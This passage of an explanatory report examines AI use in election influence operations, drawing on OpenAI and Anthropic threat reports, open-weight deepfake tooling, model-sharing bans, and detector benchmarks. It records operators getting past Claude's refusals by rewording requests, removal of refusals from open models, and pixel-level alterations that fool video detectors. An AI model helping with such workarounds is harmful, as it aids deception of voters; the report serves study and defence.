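Developers publish more detail about influence operations, in threat reports that describe selected cases and the accounts they banned. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) concluded that the operations the company had stopped by May 2024 had not significantly increased their audiences by using its services. Ben Nimmo, who leads this work at OpenAI, told NPR that AI helps with volume and translation but not with the main problem, getting material in front of people in a credible way (Michigan Public (2024)). After the November election, OpenAI said it had seen no election-related operation go viral in the United States by using its models.

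OpenAI and Anthropic both rate the reach of influence operations on the six-category Breakout Scale. Category 1 material stays within one community on one platform. Category 2 material usually appears on several platforms but shows no sign of reaching real audiences. Category 3 requires some sign that material has reached real audiences, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*. Operations have received Category 4 for getting material into news outlets and Category 5 for drawing a public response from a politician.

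The scale doesn't measure how many people saw or believed the material. In an earlier case, OpenAI rated a Chinese operation Category 4 for placing articles in Latin American media, even though it could not determine how many readers engaged with the articles. The operators may have paid for the space.

### A hoax in Peru and seven invented journalists

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes one Russian and one Iranian operation. The Russian operators targeted Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there but also to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. They mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR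 that this shortcut helped get them caught.

In one of those reports, the operators described posing as a regional education authority in Peru. They emailed schools instructions to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that at least one school held such an event. After a Polish news report about the event, a far-right member of the European Parliament suggested barring Bandera's supporters from entry. OpenAI rated the operation Category 5, the highest rating it had given.

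That rating describes the whole operation, and ChatGPT seems to have done little of the work. The hoax needed a false email address, plausible instructions and schools that would follow them. The operators also ran a research centre whose local employees apparently did not know that they worked for Russians. Lautman (2026) reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that the centre published more than 60 articles, many of them original research. ChatGPT contributed more directly to some fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that some of these circulated online and that some of the operation's false claims prompted fact-checks and official denials.

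Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that the operators' claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value." OpenAI confirmed that articles about the school events had appeared in Peru and Poland, but found that the operators had also claimed credit in their reports for things they had not done.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles and write pitches to editors. The articles mainly covered the war between the United States and Iran, and to a lesser extent American politics. OpenAI found almost 100 of them in about a dozen outlets and rated this part of the operation Category 4. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which hardly anyone answered, and OpenAI rated those Category 2. OpenAI linked the accounts to Iran, although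 the operators had hidden their location, and thought the accounts might belong to a company working for an unidentified client.

The quality of these placements varied. One persona posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American progressive site, where anyone can post without prior review. The 21 or more articles that NBC News found in the Middle East Monitor are better evidence that the fakes got past editors. Linvill thought an Iranian operation would have found it much harder a few years ago to write English that legitimate outlets would publish. ChatGPT therefore probably contributed more to the Iranian campaign than to the Peruvian hoax, even though the hoax got the higher rating.

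### Anthropic's election cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers nine influence operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Four concerned elections or party politics in a particular country.

| Target and operator | How Anthropic found it | What Claude contributed | Evidence of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moldova: a former editor-in-chief at a Russian state outlet | Its own detection systems | Russian-language articles based on local news, polls and social media posts | One matching Telegram post had about 2,000 views; similar headlines ran on a Russian state news agency |
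| Malaysia: a Turkish technology company | Its own detection systems | Software to target voters and run about 1,000 fake X accounts; rewritten news; invented dossiers | Category 2 |
| Bangladesh: one supporter of the Awami League, a party out of power | Its own investigations | At least 1,500 headlines, 300 false stories and 1,500 image prompts | Category 3 |
| Kenya: one person who also did marketing for shops | A tip from OpenAI | Batches of 50 pro-government posts that were supposed to look spontaneous | Category 1 |

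In the Moldovan case, the editor spread fabricated claims about President Maia Sandu before the parliamentary election of 28 September 2025. The cases in Anthropic's report date from December onward, so the company must have banned the account at least two months after the vote.

In Malaysia, Claude was used mainly for programming. The Turkish company sold election manipulation as a service, and its software combined census and electoral data to target voters in all 222 constituencies. The software also controlled how many artificial views each politician's posts would get, and someone requested a million for the prime minister's account. Claude refused several requests and identified one dossier as material for political defamation. The operators then negotiated milder wording and kept building. Defamation is easier for a model to recognise than the purpose of a dashboard, since much of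 the code would look the same in a legitimate marketing tool.

The Bangladeshi operator used 29 Claude accounts in rotation. Each run of a program called "fake_news_3.py" requested 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image prompts, so the totals in the table amount to about 100 runs. The operator intended the output for livestreams aimed at rural viewers with limited literacy. Claude can't make images, and Anthropic thinks the operator probably used the prompts with other companies' models. If so, at least one other developer could have noticed the same campaign in its own logs.

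The reach ratings for these cases involve a good deal of judgement, and another investigator could reasonably have given both operations the same rating. Anthropic placed the Malaysian operation in Category 2 because it saw no breakout into real communities. It placed the Bangladeshi one in Category 3 after finding matching videos on several channels, though it found no evidence that the videos had reached anyone beyond those channels' audiences.

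### Why low reach is hard to interpret

Anthropic says that most of the content it found drew little or no real engagement. One explanation is that making text easier to produce doesn't solve the distribution problem Nimmo described. Another is that Anthropic closed some accounts before their operators had built an audience, in which case enforcement partly caused the low reach.

An operation that Anthropic traced to a French advertising agency offers some evidence for the first explanation. The agency used Claude to help fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, for audiences in countries including the United States and Brazil. More than 250 fake accounts commented on X. Anthropic rated the operation Category 2 and says it acted early, but the sites were already publishing in September 2025, at least two and a half months before the earliest ban in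 the report. Most of the articles had attracted little visible attention, whereas the Russians behind the Peruvian school hoax got much further with a false email address.

The operations with the widest real audiences in Anthropic's report used state media, including radio and television. Claude can help an operator with a broadcaster produce more scripts with fewer staff, but that operator already has an audience and doesn't need anything to go viral. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) similarly writes that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it remains uncertain whether the campaigns change public opinion.

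### Whom the reports leave out

A developer can report only on people it caught using its own service. Its records don't include operators who ran a model on their own computers or used a competitor's service. Some users are also much easier to catch than others. The Russians who targeted Latin America described their work to ChatGPT in detail. Iranian propagandists hid their location from Anthropic but repeatedly named their institutions and roles in conversation. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users who asked ChatGPT to polish work reports that revealed how they avoided detection.

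An operator who asks only for a few ordinary paragraphs leaves far fewer clues, so the published cases probably overrepresent operators who reveal a lot in their requests. The cases may also overstate how much influence operations use AI for paperwork, because developers identify the operators through that paperwork.

The developer then decides which cases to publish. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases rather than typical misuse. Commercial interests could also affect the choice. In June 2026, OpenAI exposed accounts, probably Chinese, that had used ChatGPT to stir up anger about American data centers. CyberScoop pointed out that OpenAI is not neutral here, since it has been raising money to build data centers. OpenAI doesn't seem to have exaggerated the threat. It gave the data center campaign and a related one on tariffs low ratings of 1 and 2, and Nimmo stressed that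 the debate was genuine and already existed. But outsiders can't check which other cases the company investigated and left out.

The number of published cases is a poor measure of how common such operations are. OpenAI had exposed 30 in two and a half years by October 2026, and Anthropic described nine from about eight months, so each company was publishing roughly one a month. That rate depends on how many investigators a company employs and how many cases they write up. Nobody can calculate from either figure what share of operations a developer catches, because the total is unknown.

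Anthropic's nine cases also don't include any American candidate or party committee that broke the company's rules. OpenAI says it restricts or closes accounts that break its election rules, but its 2026 election statement doesn't report how often it has done so for mass campaign messaging. The public record therefore contains much more about covert foreign operators than about the consultants who make most American political content, and too little to determine whether the rules on campaign use affected those consultants.

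### What monitoring adds to a refusal

By monitoring accounts, developers can learn who made a refused request and what else that person is doing. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the same user also asked it to edit status reports on covert operations against critics in China and abroad. From these reports, OpenAI learned of what it called a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort.

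OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that a Chinese influence operator had used more than one AI model. No single developer sees all of such an operator's work, so one company's information can help another. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after OpenAI warned it about a repeat offender on OpenAI's service. The Kenyan case is direct evidence that operators use several companies' models, but it doesn't show whether the person started using Claude because OpenAI had closed an account.

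Outside investigators can supply leads too. In July 2026, All Eyes on Wagner's *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* revealed invoices for both services and linked them to a key figure in the Central African Republic who worked with Politology, a Russian influence organisation. A tip from the same group led Anthropic to an account that it assessed as belonging to Politology's media coordinator there. The invoices could show only that somebody had paid for the tools, but from the account Anthropic learned that the coordinator had used Claude to write daily material for a local radio station, keep track of opposition politicians and draft employment contracts that required loyalty to the president. Anthropic rated the operation Category 4.

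Claude refused the coordinator's most dangerous request, to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. The coordinator then switched to accusations from anonymous sources. Only closing the account ended the use of Claude, and a determined user may return. Anthropic expects the Bangladeshi operator to open new accounts and has built detectors for the same pattern of requests.

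## Open-weight models run on the user's own computer

When someone downloads an open-weight model, the developer loses every control that depends on seeing requests or closing accounts. If the developer adds watermarks or signed metadata on its own servers, files generated on the user's computer won't have them.

The developer's choice of training data, any refusals it trained into the model, and the licence can remain in place after a user downloads the model, but users can often remove or ignore these safeguards.

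A vendor that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can apply most of the controls used on hosted models, but it may not want to. StarryAI blocked none of the requests in Greene and colleagues' 2024 test.

| Control | Hosted model | Open-weight model on a vendor's server | Open-weight model on the user's computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request filters, rewriting, account bans | Developer or vendor applies them | Vendor can apply them | None |
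| Watermark or signed metadata | Developer or vendor can add it | Vendor can add it | Depends on the user |
| Trained refusals, choice of training data | In place | In place unless someone has modified the model | In place unless someone has modified the model |
| Terms or licence | Developer can close the account | Developer can threaten to sue the vendor | Developer rarely knows of a breach |

### What people can make at home

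The main hardware limit is the memory of the computer's graphics card, which has to hold the model's parameters while the model runs. A language model with 8 billion parameters needs 16 gigabytes (GB) at two bytes per parameter, a common size. Compressed versions that use half a byte per parameter need only about 4 GB but lose some quality. This compression lets an ordinary laptop run the small Llama model from the persuasion experiments.

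Image and video models need more graphics memory. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) lists 8 GB as the requirement for SDXL, an image model that Stability AI released in 2023, and 24 GB for Wan 2.1, a video model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Many gaming computers have 8 GB, but only expensive cards have 24 GB, which the researchers say is out of reach for many users. After buying the card, though, the user pays only for electricity.

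Users can choose from many open video models. Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) used eight to test video detectors in *CivicBench*, including models from Alibaba, Tencent and NVIDIA. The eight models have between 1.3 billion and 10 billion parameters, and the researchers note that open video models can run on a single consumer graphics card. Voice-cloning models are generally smaller, and developers have released several with open weights.

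Cui and colleagues studied a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where users trade nonconsensual sexual images of real people. The board isn't political, but its users, much like political forgers, want realistic fakes of particular people that most mainstream services would refuse to make. Over 41 days in early 2026, the researchers identified 24,105 such images and videos. Software that estimates which model made a file attributed 42.4 percent of the fully synthetic images to SDXL and its relatives, and 66.5 percent of the videos to Wan.

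Making these files takes some patience but little expertise. One guide that users shared explains how to run Wan without a background in machine learning and how to cut the time per clip from 50 minutes to five. Most videos on the board last five to eight seconds, so a video as long as the Republican committee's 85-second one of James Talarico would require 11 to 17 clips. At five minutes each, they would take roughly an hour to an hour and a half of computing if every clip worked the first time. The maker would also have to keep the face, voice and background consistent across clips.

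People without the skill or the hardware can ask someone else to make a deepfake. On the 4chan board, requesters post a photograph and a description, and a small group of more skilled users makes the fakes. The most prolific of them made 780 of the items that Cui and colleagues identified.

Tools like Wan also weaken the protection that new candidates had when image models couldn't reproduce their faces. Wan can animate a single photograph, and nearly every candidate has a portrait on a campaign website.

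Most hosted services would refuse these requests, so the popularity of open models on 4chan doesn't show that they are as good as hosted ones. The persuasion experiments compared the two directly for text, and the small Llama model, without extra help, was about half as persuasive as the best hosted model. Both kinds of model have improved since, so the gap may have changed. A forger doesn't always need the best model, since even the crude Slovak recording spread widely.

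### A Russian network that runs its own language model

CopyCop, also known as Storm-1516, is a Russian network of fake news websites and the clearest documented case of a covert political operation that runs its own model. According to *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), by the security company Recorded Future, the network set up about 300 sites in roughly the first nine months of 2025, posing as local newspapers, political parties and fact-checkers. Recorded Future thinks John Mark Dougan, the former Florida deputy sheriff who helped produce the fake videos about Tim Walz, very likely runs the sites with support from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

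The investigators had no developer's logs to work from, so they relied on the operators' mistakes and Dougan's own statements:

- An article on one of the sites included a stray note in which the model gave January 2023 as the limit of its knowledge.
- A web address linked to Dougan showed a login page for Open WebUI, a program that people often use to chat with models on their own servers.
- In an interview with French media, Dougan showed a script that used Ollama, software for running models locally.
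- At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, he mentioned an "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama and said he had asked the Russian state news agency TASS for articles to train models on.

The Washington Post and the US Treasury had separately reported that the GRU paid for Dougan's servers. Taken together, the evidence that CopyCop ran its own models is strong, but the evidence for the exact model is weaker. Recorded Future looked for modified Llama models whose knowledge ended at about the right time, then named the two most popular as likely candidates. Models often give the wrong date for when their knowledge ends, and Dougan may have picked a less popular version.

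Dougan complained in Moscow that "there are no very good models" for amplifying Russian news, because Western ones had a Western bias. His switch to a modified open model looks like displacement, but it isn't clear whether a refusal, a ban or the tone of the answers prompted it. He also had a state sponsor to pay for the servers, unlike most people whose requests ChatGPT refuses.

The switch may help explain why CopyCop's articles contained so many stray notes. Recorded Future thinks removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions. One site ended an "exclusive" on Russian military plans with a remark about how objective the rewrite was. But people who paste carelessly from hosted chatbots leave similar notes in their text, so the modified model may not be the only cause.

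CopyCop's operators used the language model mainly to fill the sites with rewritten news so that they looked genuine. Of 35 sites aimed at Americans, 29 had carried only such rewrites when the investigators examined them. Most of CopyCop's reach came from forged documents, fake whistleblowers and deepfakes spread by paid or sympathetic influencers. Its stories regularly reached Categories 3 and 4 on the Breakout Scale. Better safeguards in Llama would have made the filler more expensive, but the operators could still have copied real articles by hand and published the same forgeries.

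The ban on disinformation in Llama's licence had no visible effect on CopyCop. A licence deters misuse through the threat of lawsuits, and CopyCop's operator, who is in Moscow and has military backing, has little reason to fear being sued.

### Flux and the pictures of riots

Operation Overload, another pro-Russian campaign, impersonates news outlets and well-known people. The Finnish company CheckFirst investigated it with Reset Tech, a London non-profit. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* lists Ukraine, France, Germany, Poland and Moldova as the main countries whose elections and politics the campaign targeted. *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* (Gilbert, 2025) reports that the two organizations found 230 pieces of content from the year to June 2024 and 587 from the eight months to May 2025, an increase from about 19 a month to 73. The operators made most of the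 later material with the help of AI.

The investigators identified only one of the tools, Flux, an image generator from the German company Black Forest Labs. They based this on pictures that supposedly showed Muslim migrants rioting in Berlin and Paris. SightEngine, a commercial image detector, gave a 99 percent likelihood that Flux had made several of them. The investigators then entered prompts such as "angry Muslim men" into Flux and got pictures in much the same style.

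This makes Flux likely but not certain. The 99 percent is the program's own confidence, which can be much higher than its accuracy. In spring 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, gave 15 genuine photographs to five detectors, including SightEngine. The detectors called the photographs AI-generated in 10 of the 75 checks (13 percent). NewsGuard was testing whether detectors can tell real pictures from fake ones, not whether they can name the generator, but the result is still a reason for caution about a detector's score. The recreated pictures are some further evidence for Flux, although another generator might have produced a similar style.

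The evidence also does not show where the operators ran Flux. Black Forest Labs publishes the weights of some versions and offers hosted access. The company told Gilbert that its safeguards include metadata identifying images as AI-made, but the pictures that the investigators reviewed had none. The operators may have run the model themselves, or used a hosted version and lost the metadata when they copied or uploaded the files.

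A ban on depicting candidates would not have covered the riot pictures, because they showed anonymous crowds. The campaign's voice clones are closer to what such bans are meant to stop. One video combined real footage of Isabelle Bourdon, a French university lecturer, with a cloned voice that urged Germans to riot and vote for the far-right party AfD. But Bourdon isn't a politician, so a list of protected candidates would not have included her either.

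### Model-sharing sites as a second point of control

Most people get open models from websites such as Hugging Face or Civitai, where users also share modified versions. Many of these are small add-on files, known as LoRAs, that let an existing image model reproduce a particular style or person's face. The sites can remove such files even though the model's original developer no longer controls them.

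In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute found 34,439 models on Civitai tagged "Celebrity", which almost always meant that the model made realistic pictures of a real person. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times by the end of 2024. Making such a model took as few as 20 photographs, a graphics card with 24 GB of memory and about 15 minutes.

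None of the 100 most popular models depicted an individual politician. Forty-six depicted people who work in film and television, 25 musicians, 14 performers in sexual content and 13 internet personalities, and the other two covered mixed groups. In a closer review of about 2,000 models, Hawkins and colleagues found that 96 percent depicted women, many of them apparently for sexual images. These figures show how easy it is to make a model of a particular person, but they provide little evidence of how often people do so for political purposes. Someone who wants a fake of a president may not need an add-on, since the original model may already be able to generate the president's face.

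In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* attributes the decision to new laws and pressure from payment processors. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) applied the ban to any depiction of a real person, sexual or not, including public figures in harmless scenes.

The site deleted at least 50,000 models, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Users had organised to save copies, and they uploaded more than 5,000 of the deleted models to Hugging Face under names such as "Test model". Searching there for a celebrity's name didn't turn them up, but a separate website listed what each file was. Two of the reuploaded models depicted Vladimir Putin. People could use those to mock him, the article notes, so the ban also removed tools for political satire.

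About a tenth of the deleted models had reappeared in one place within months. The true share is higher because people also kept copies elsewhere. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found that 4chan users shared noticeably more models and related files in July and August 2025, two months after the ban, and suggests that some of the trade had moved there. But the increase was brief, and the timing alone doesn't prove that the ban caused it.

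By early 2026, 4chan users were getting nearly all their sexually explicit models from a single archive of deleted files. Cui and colleagues found that the original hosting sites had removed 63 percent of these models at least once, yet all were still available. This shows that deletion often fails, but the failure rate can't be estimated from this sample, because an archive of deleted files will contain many deleted models and none that disappeared completely.

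Hugging Face's rules are less clear. The company was hosting thousands of models of real people. Hawkins and colleagues quoted a ban on content published without the consent of the people it represents, and concluded that every model of a real person they found there probably broke it. 404 Media, writing after the Civitai ban, found nothing in the policy that explicitly forbade such models. The wording may have changed in between, or the two may have read it differently.

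Licences have more force against such sites than against individual users. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, call usage terms "effectively unenforceable" once anyone can download the model. But when Stability AI banned sexually explicit uses of its models in July 2025, Civitai withdrew Stability AI's core models from its online image generator, according to Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025). Civitai is a company that has to satisfy its investors and payment provider. The change did not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

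Restrictions on sharing also protect politicians less than they protect private individuals. A campaign or covert operator that wants an add-on for a candidate can easily find 20 photographs and make its own. Removing shared add-ons mainly affects people who would have downloaded one but wouldn't have made their own.

### Limits built into the weights

A developer can try to make a model that lacks the unwanted ability, most simply by removing certain material from the training data. Stability AI's image models provide a rough natural experiment. The company trained its first Stable Diffusion models on largely unfiltered internet images, removed adult content for version 2, and seems to have put some back for SDXL. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for sexual images and model variants from each generation.

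| Model | Adult content in training data | Search hits for explicit images | Explicit variants | Explicit variants per ordinary variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | Largely unfiltered | More than 179,000 | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Filtered out | 128 | 186 | 0.20 |
| SDXL | Not disclosed | At least 300,000 | 19,015 | 0.69 |

Filtering doesn't directly explain all of the drop in explicit variants for version 2, because ordinary variants fell sharply too. The last two columns imply that version 2 had only about 930 ordinary variants, compared with about 76,000 for version 1. Explicit variants fell by a factor of about 200 and ordinary ones by a factor of about 80, so the explicit share fell much less than the number of explicit variants. Some users said they had abandoned version 2 because it couldn't make sexual images, so the filter may also have caused part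 of the general decline.

The comparison also doesn't show that people made fewer sexual images overall. The filter made the new model less useful for making them, but version 1 was still available to anyone who preferred it.

Wan is a less encouraging case. Alibaba says in its technical report that it filtered inappropriate material from all its training data, but gives almost no detail. Wan still became the main video model on the 4chan board, helped by users who trained it further on sexual material.

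Developers can also train a finished model to forget a concept, which researchers call unlearning. Kamachee and colleagues describe most current methods as brittle, because further training or unusual prompts can bring back some of what the model lost. One newer method withstood up to 2,500 steps of retraining on explicit images and still let the model learn from harmless ones. This resistance makes misuse slower and more expensive, but a patient user can keep training.

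Few developers of open video models report trying any of this. Kamachee and colleagues checked the documentation of ten popular models and wrote to all the developers. Only two said they had filtered sexual material, and one of those said so only by email. None reported testing what happens when users train the model further, even though modified versions account for much of the misuse. Five of the ten licences prohibited intimate images made without consent.

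All these results concern sexual images, and political deception would be much harder to filter out. A developer can remove nudity from the training data and still have a useful model. But a fake announcement that a candidate has withdrawn needs only a person in a suit, a lectern and some flags, and a model trained without such images would be useless for ordinary work. Removing politicians' faces is more feasible. One user complained that Stable Diffusion 2 was "pretty poor" at celebrities as well as nudity. However, if a model can animate photographs, users can still give it a photograph of the politician.

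### Detecting video that carries no mark

Since people can make video at home without a watermark or metadata, platforms and journalists have to judge many files by their content alone. CivicBench tests how well software does this for political video. Cakiroglu and colleagues wrote 1,350 prompts for scenes such as speeches, rallies and press briefings, all with invented politicians, and had the eight open models render each one. They compared these 10,800 clips with 2,632 real ones from sources such as the White House, the US Senate and the Kremlin.

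The researchers first tested six published detectors trained on general video. They used a standard measure, the chance that a detector scores a random fake higher than a random real clip. Guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect detector would get 1. The six got between 0.45 and 0.78, so the worst did no better than guessing. At the sensitivity set in training, they wrongly flagged 11 to 15 percent of the real political clips, instead of the intended 5 percent.

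The team's own detector, Tau-Anchor, scored 0.94. At a setting that wrongly flagged 5 percent of real clips, it caught 78 percent of the fakes. That is a large improvement, but fakes may be rare among the videos a fact-checker receives. If 50 of 1,000 clips were AI-generated, Tau-Anchor would flag about 39 of them, along with about 48 real clips.

Tau-Anchor's results also varied by generator. It caught 99.6 percent of the clips from NVIDIA's SANA-Video but only 59 percent of those from Lightricks's LTX-Video. On a separate collection of 71 real official statements and 213 fakes, its score fell to 0.72, while none of the published detectors scored above 0.46. The same researchers designed CivicBench and Tau-Anchor. They didn't train the detector on the benchmark's clips, but its lower score on outside material may still be a better guide to how it would do in practice.

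Detectors did far worse on clips that the researchers had altered to fool them. A pixel's brightness runs from 0 to 255, and the researchers changed each pixel by at most one, two or four steps, which is hard to see. They tried both to hide fakes and to make real footage look fake. The table shows the results for changes of up to two steps.

| Detector | Fakes caught, unaltered | Fakes caught, altered | Real clips flagged, altered |
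|---|---|---|---|
| Best published general detector | 36% | 0% | 100% |
| Best earlier detector designed to resist alteration | 39% | 29% | 30% |
| Tau-Anchor | 78% | 67% | 14% |

A detector gives each clip a score and flags it if the score passes a threshold. Altering a clip can make the detector mislabel it if the alteration can move the score across that threshold. One published detector would have missed a typical fake after a change of less than a tenth of a step, which is smaller than any change a video file can store. Tau-Anchor's scores move less in response to small changes because its makers built it on an image model trained on altered pictures.

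In most of these tests, the attacker knew exactly how the detector worked, which a real forger often would not. But one method needed only the detector's scores and up to 1,000 attempts, so a public tool that shows a precise score gives forgers useful feedback. Depending on the detector, 74 to 84 percent of the altered fakes that fooled it still did so after the compression that a typical upload applies.

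CivicBench leaves out some common kinds of fake. Its AI clips are entirely synthetic, but the Irish video mixed real and generated footage, and the Bourdon video put a cloned voice over real pictures. A detector that looks for synthetic images might miss the Bourdon video.

For the liar's dividend, detectors' false alarms on altered real footage are the more serious weakness. A politician's supporter could make invisible changes to a genuine recording, upload it and then cite the detector's verdict as proof of forgery. Clark and Lewandowsky's results with false warnings suggest that this would sway some viewers. Journalists can counter the claim if they have the original file or a second recording of the same event, because the supporter can alter only the uploaded copies.

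## Arguments over whether developer restrictions are worth having

People who consider developer restrictions pointless usually argue from the existence of open-weight models. Their argument has four steps:

1. Capable open-weight models exist.
2. People who want to deceive voters can use them.
3. People whom a hosted service refuses will switch to them.
4. The people who switch cause most of the harm.

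If all four claims were true, refusals would mainly inconvenience people who meant no harm. The first is clearly true, since people already use open models to make realistic fakes and fill fake news sites. The other three are true only of some people.

### Who can switch and who does the harm

Greene and colleagues respond to the argument that restrictions are futile. They accept that sophisticated influence operations may use open models, but say the average internet user lacks the technical knowledge or hardware to adapt and run one. This was more accurate when they ran their tests in 2024 than it is now. They expected better models and home hardware to weaken their point, and step-by-step guides have since made local video generation easier. People without the skill can also ask somebody else to make a fake. But somebody who wants one picture of a senator for a group chat is still unlikely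 to install software to make it.

A refused user may not need an open model, because it is easier to try another company's website. Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s campaign, for example, moved its chatbot to a different company's model. One developer's refusals therefore achieve more if its competitors refuse the same requests. No study has followed refused users, so the number who switch is unknown.

Greene and colleagues argue that most misleading political posts come from ordinary people rather than from organised influence campaigns. If so, developers should concentrate on the tools ordinary people use. But the two studies they cite are about Russian accounts on Twitter in 2016 and misinformation on Facebook in 2020, before image generators were widely available. Spreading a fake is also different from making one. If one skilled person makes a video and 10,000 ordinary users share it, ordinary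 users do nearly all the spreading, but a developer could have refused only the person who made it.

Greene and colleagues add that even Russia and Iran were caught using OpenAI's tools. So state-backed operators don't always switch to open models, perhaps because hosted ones are better or more convenient. But these cases don't show how many operators had already switched to models that leave no record with OpenAI.

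### A simple model of displacement

The benefit of a restriction depends on who would otherwise do the harm, how often the developer refuses them, and how often they then get the same result elsewhere:

harm prevented = the sum, over all groups, of (share of harm) × (chance of refusal) × (1 − chance of displacement)

The table applies this formula to two imaginary elections. All the numbers are invented. The chance of refusal is 0.8 for everyone.

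| Group | Chance of displacement | Share of harm, election A | Harm prevented, election A | Share of harm, election B | Harm prevented, election B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual users | 0.2 | 70% | 44.8% | 20% | 12.8% |
| Campaigns | 0.8 | 20% | 3.2% | 60% | 9.6% |
| Covert operators | 0.95 | 10% | 0.4% | 20% | 0.8% |
| Total | | 100% | 48% | 100% | 23% |

The same controls prevent about half of the harm in election A and less than a quarter in election B. Two people who agree about how well the filters work and how easily each group can switch could therefore still disagree about whether refusals are worthwhile, because they have different views of who causes the harm. With these numbers, the futility argument succeeds only if covert operators cause nearly all the harm. If they caused all of it, refusals would prevent 4 percent.

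Better filters would help only modestly. In election B, refusing every harmful request would raise the total prevented from 23 to 29 percent. If more companies adopted the same rules and the chance of displacement for campaigns fell from 0.8 to 0.5, the total would rise to 38 percent. If home software became easy enough to raise the chance of displacement for casual users from 0.2 to 0.6, refusals would prevent only 26 percent in election A and 17 percent in election B.

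The formula simplifies a good deal. The chance of refusal has to cover all of a person's attempts, not just the first. Displacement is rarely all or nothing, since a refused user might make a worse fake elsewhere or finish it after the vote. People also disagree about what counts as harm. OpenAI prohibits honest mass emails from a campaign, while Anthropic has no specific ban on them, so the two companies would probably count different shares of campaign use as harmful.

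Some defenders argue that an AI company can refuse to take part in a deception even if refusing won't prevent it, just as a printer may decline to print a forged ballot notice that the shop next door will print. This is a reasonable ground for refusing to make obvious forgeries, but a weaker one for refusing to help with a campaign's honest newsletter, because helping would not involve the company in any wrong.

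Refusals might also support a social norm against campaign deepfakes. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, says the main restraint on campaigns in 2024 was their belief that voters would punish candidates who made deepfakes. In Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025), he describes that belief as "crumbling". A staffer whose request is refused may stop to think about it, but nobody has tested whether refusals change what campaigns consider acceptable.

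### Marginal risk

The futility argument depends on comparing a restricted tool with the alternatives. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) make a similar comparison for open models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They define marginal risk as the extra risk that open models create beyond that of closed models or older technology, such as web search. An open model that only repeats what people can read on Wikipedia therefore adds very little marginal risk.

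Their framework has six steps. An analyst identifies the threat and the people behind it, describes the risk that would exist without open models, and describes existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence of the risk that open models add, considers how easily society could defend against that added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues used these steps to assess seven published studies of misuse and judged six incomplete. The disinformation study did not cover existing defences or give evidence of marginal risk. They stress that an incomplete study may still be correct, but can't by itself show that open models have made society less safe.

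They also worked through two examples. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, partly because defenders can use the same tools. They judged it considerable for sexual images made without consent, because users can adapt an open model to depict a particular person and then share the adapted model with people who have no expertise.

They did not do the same for political fakes, which seem to fall between the two. For example, before generative AI, a forger could have faked a candidate's withdrawal announcement by editing real footage or hiring a lookalike. The existing defences are the candidate's denial, fact-checks and removal by platforms, which took almost 12 hours for the Connolly video in Ireland. Open models make such a forgery cheaper and leave no record with a developer. This adds little to what a national party with its own video editors can already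 do, but more to what one person with a gaming computer can do.

Marginal risk has become a common standard for judging the risks of openness, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a "high-level consensus" in favor of using it. The report also notes that nobody can recall every copy of an openly released model, so a developer that underestimates the risk can't fully correct the mistake.

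One criticism is that small increases in risk can add up. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), a study of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss model, recommends considering absolute risk as well, because a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if no single release adds much. The study is about biological and computer security risks, but the reasoning also applies to elections. If ten new models each enabled another 2 percent of the public to make a convincing fake at home (an invented figure), 20 percent would gain that ability, yet each developer could truthfully say that its own model made little difference. Hosted services can make the same excuse by pointing to a competitor that refuses less.

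The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that comparing a model with existing tools on the day of release doesn't settle how much harm will follow, because users can later train the model further and weaken its safeguards. It also says that most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically, so the criticism that Kapoor and colleagues made in 2024 still applies.

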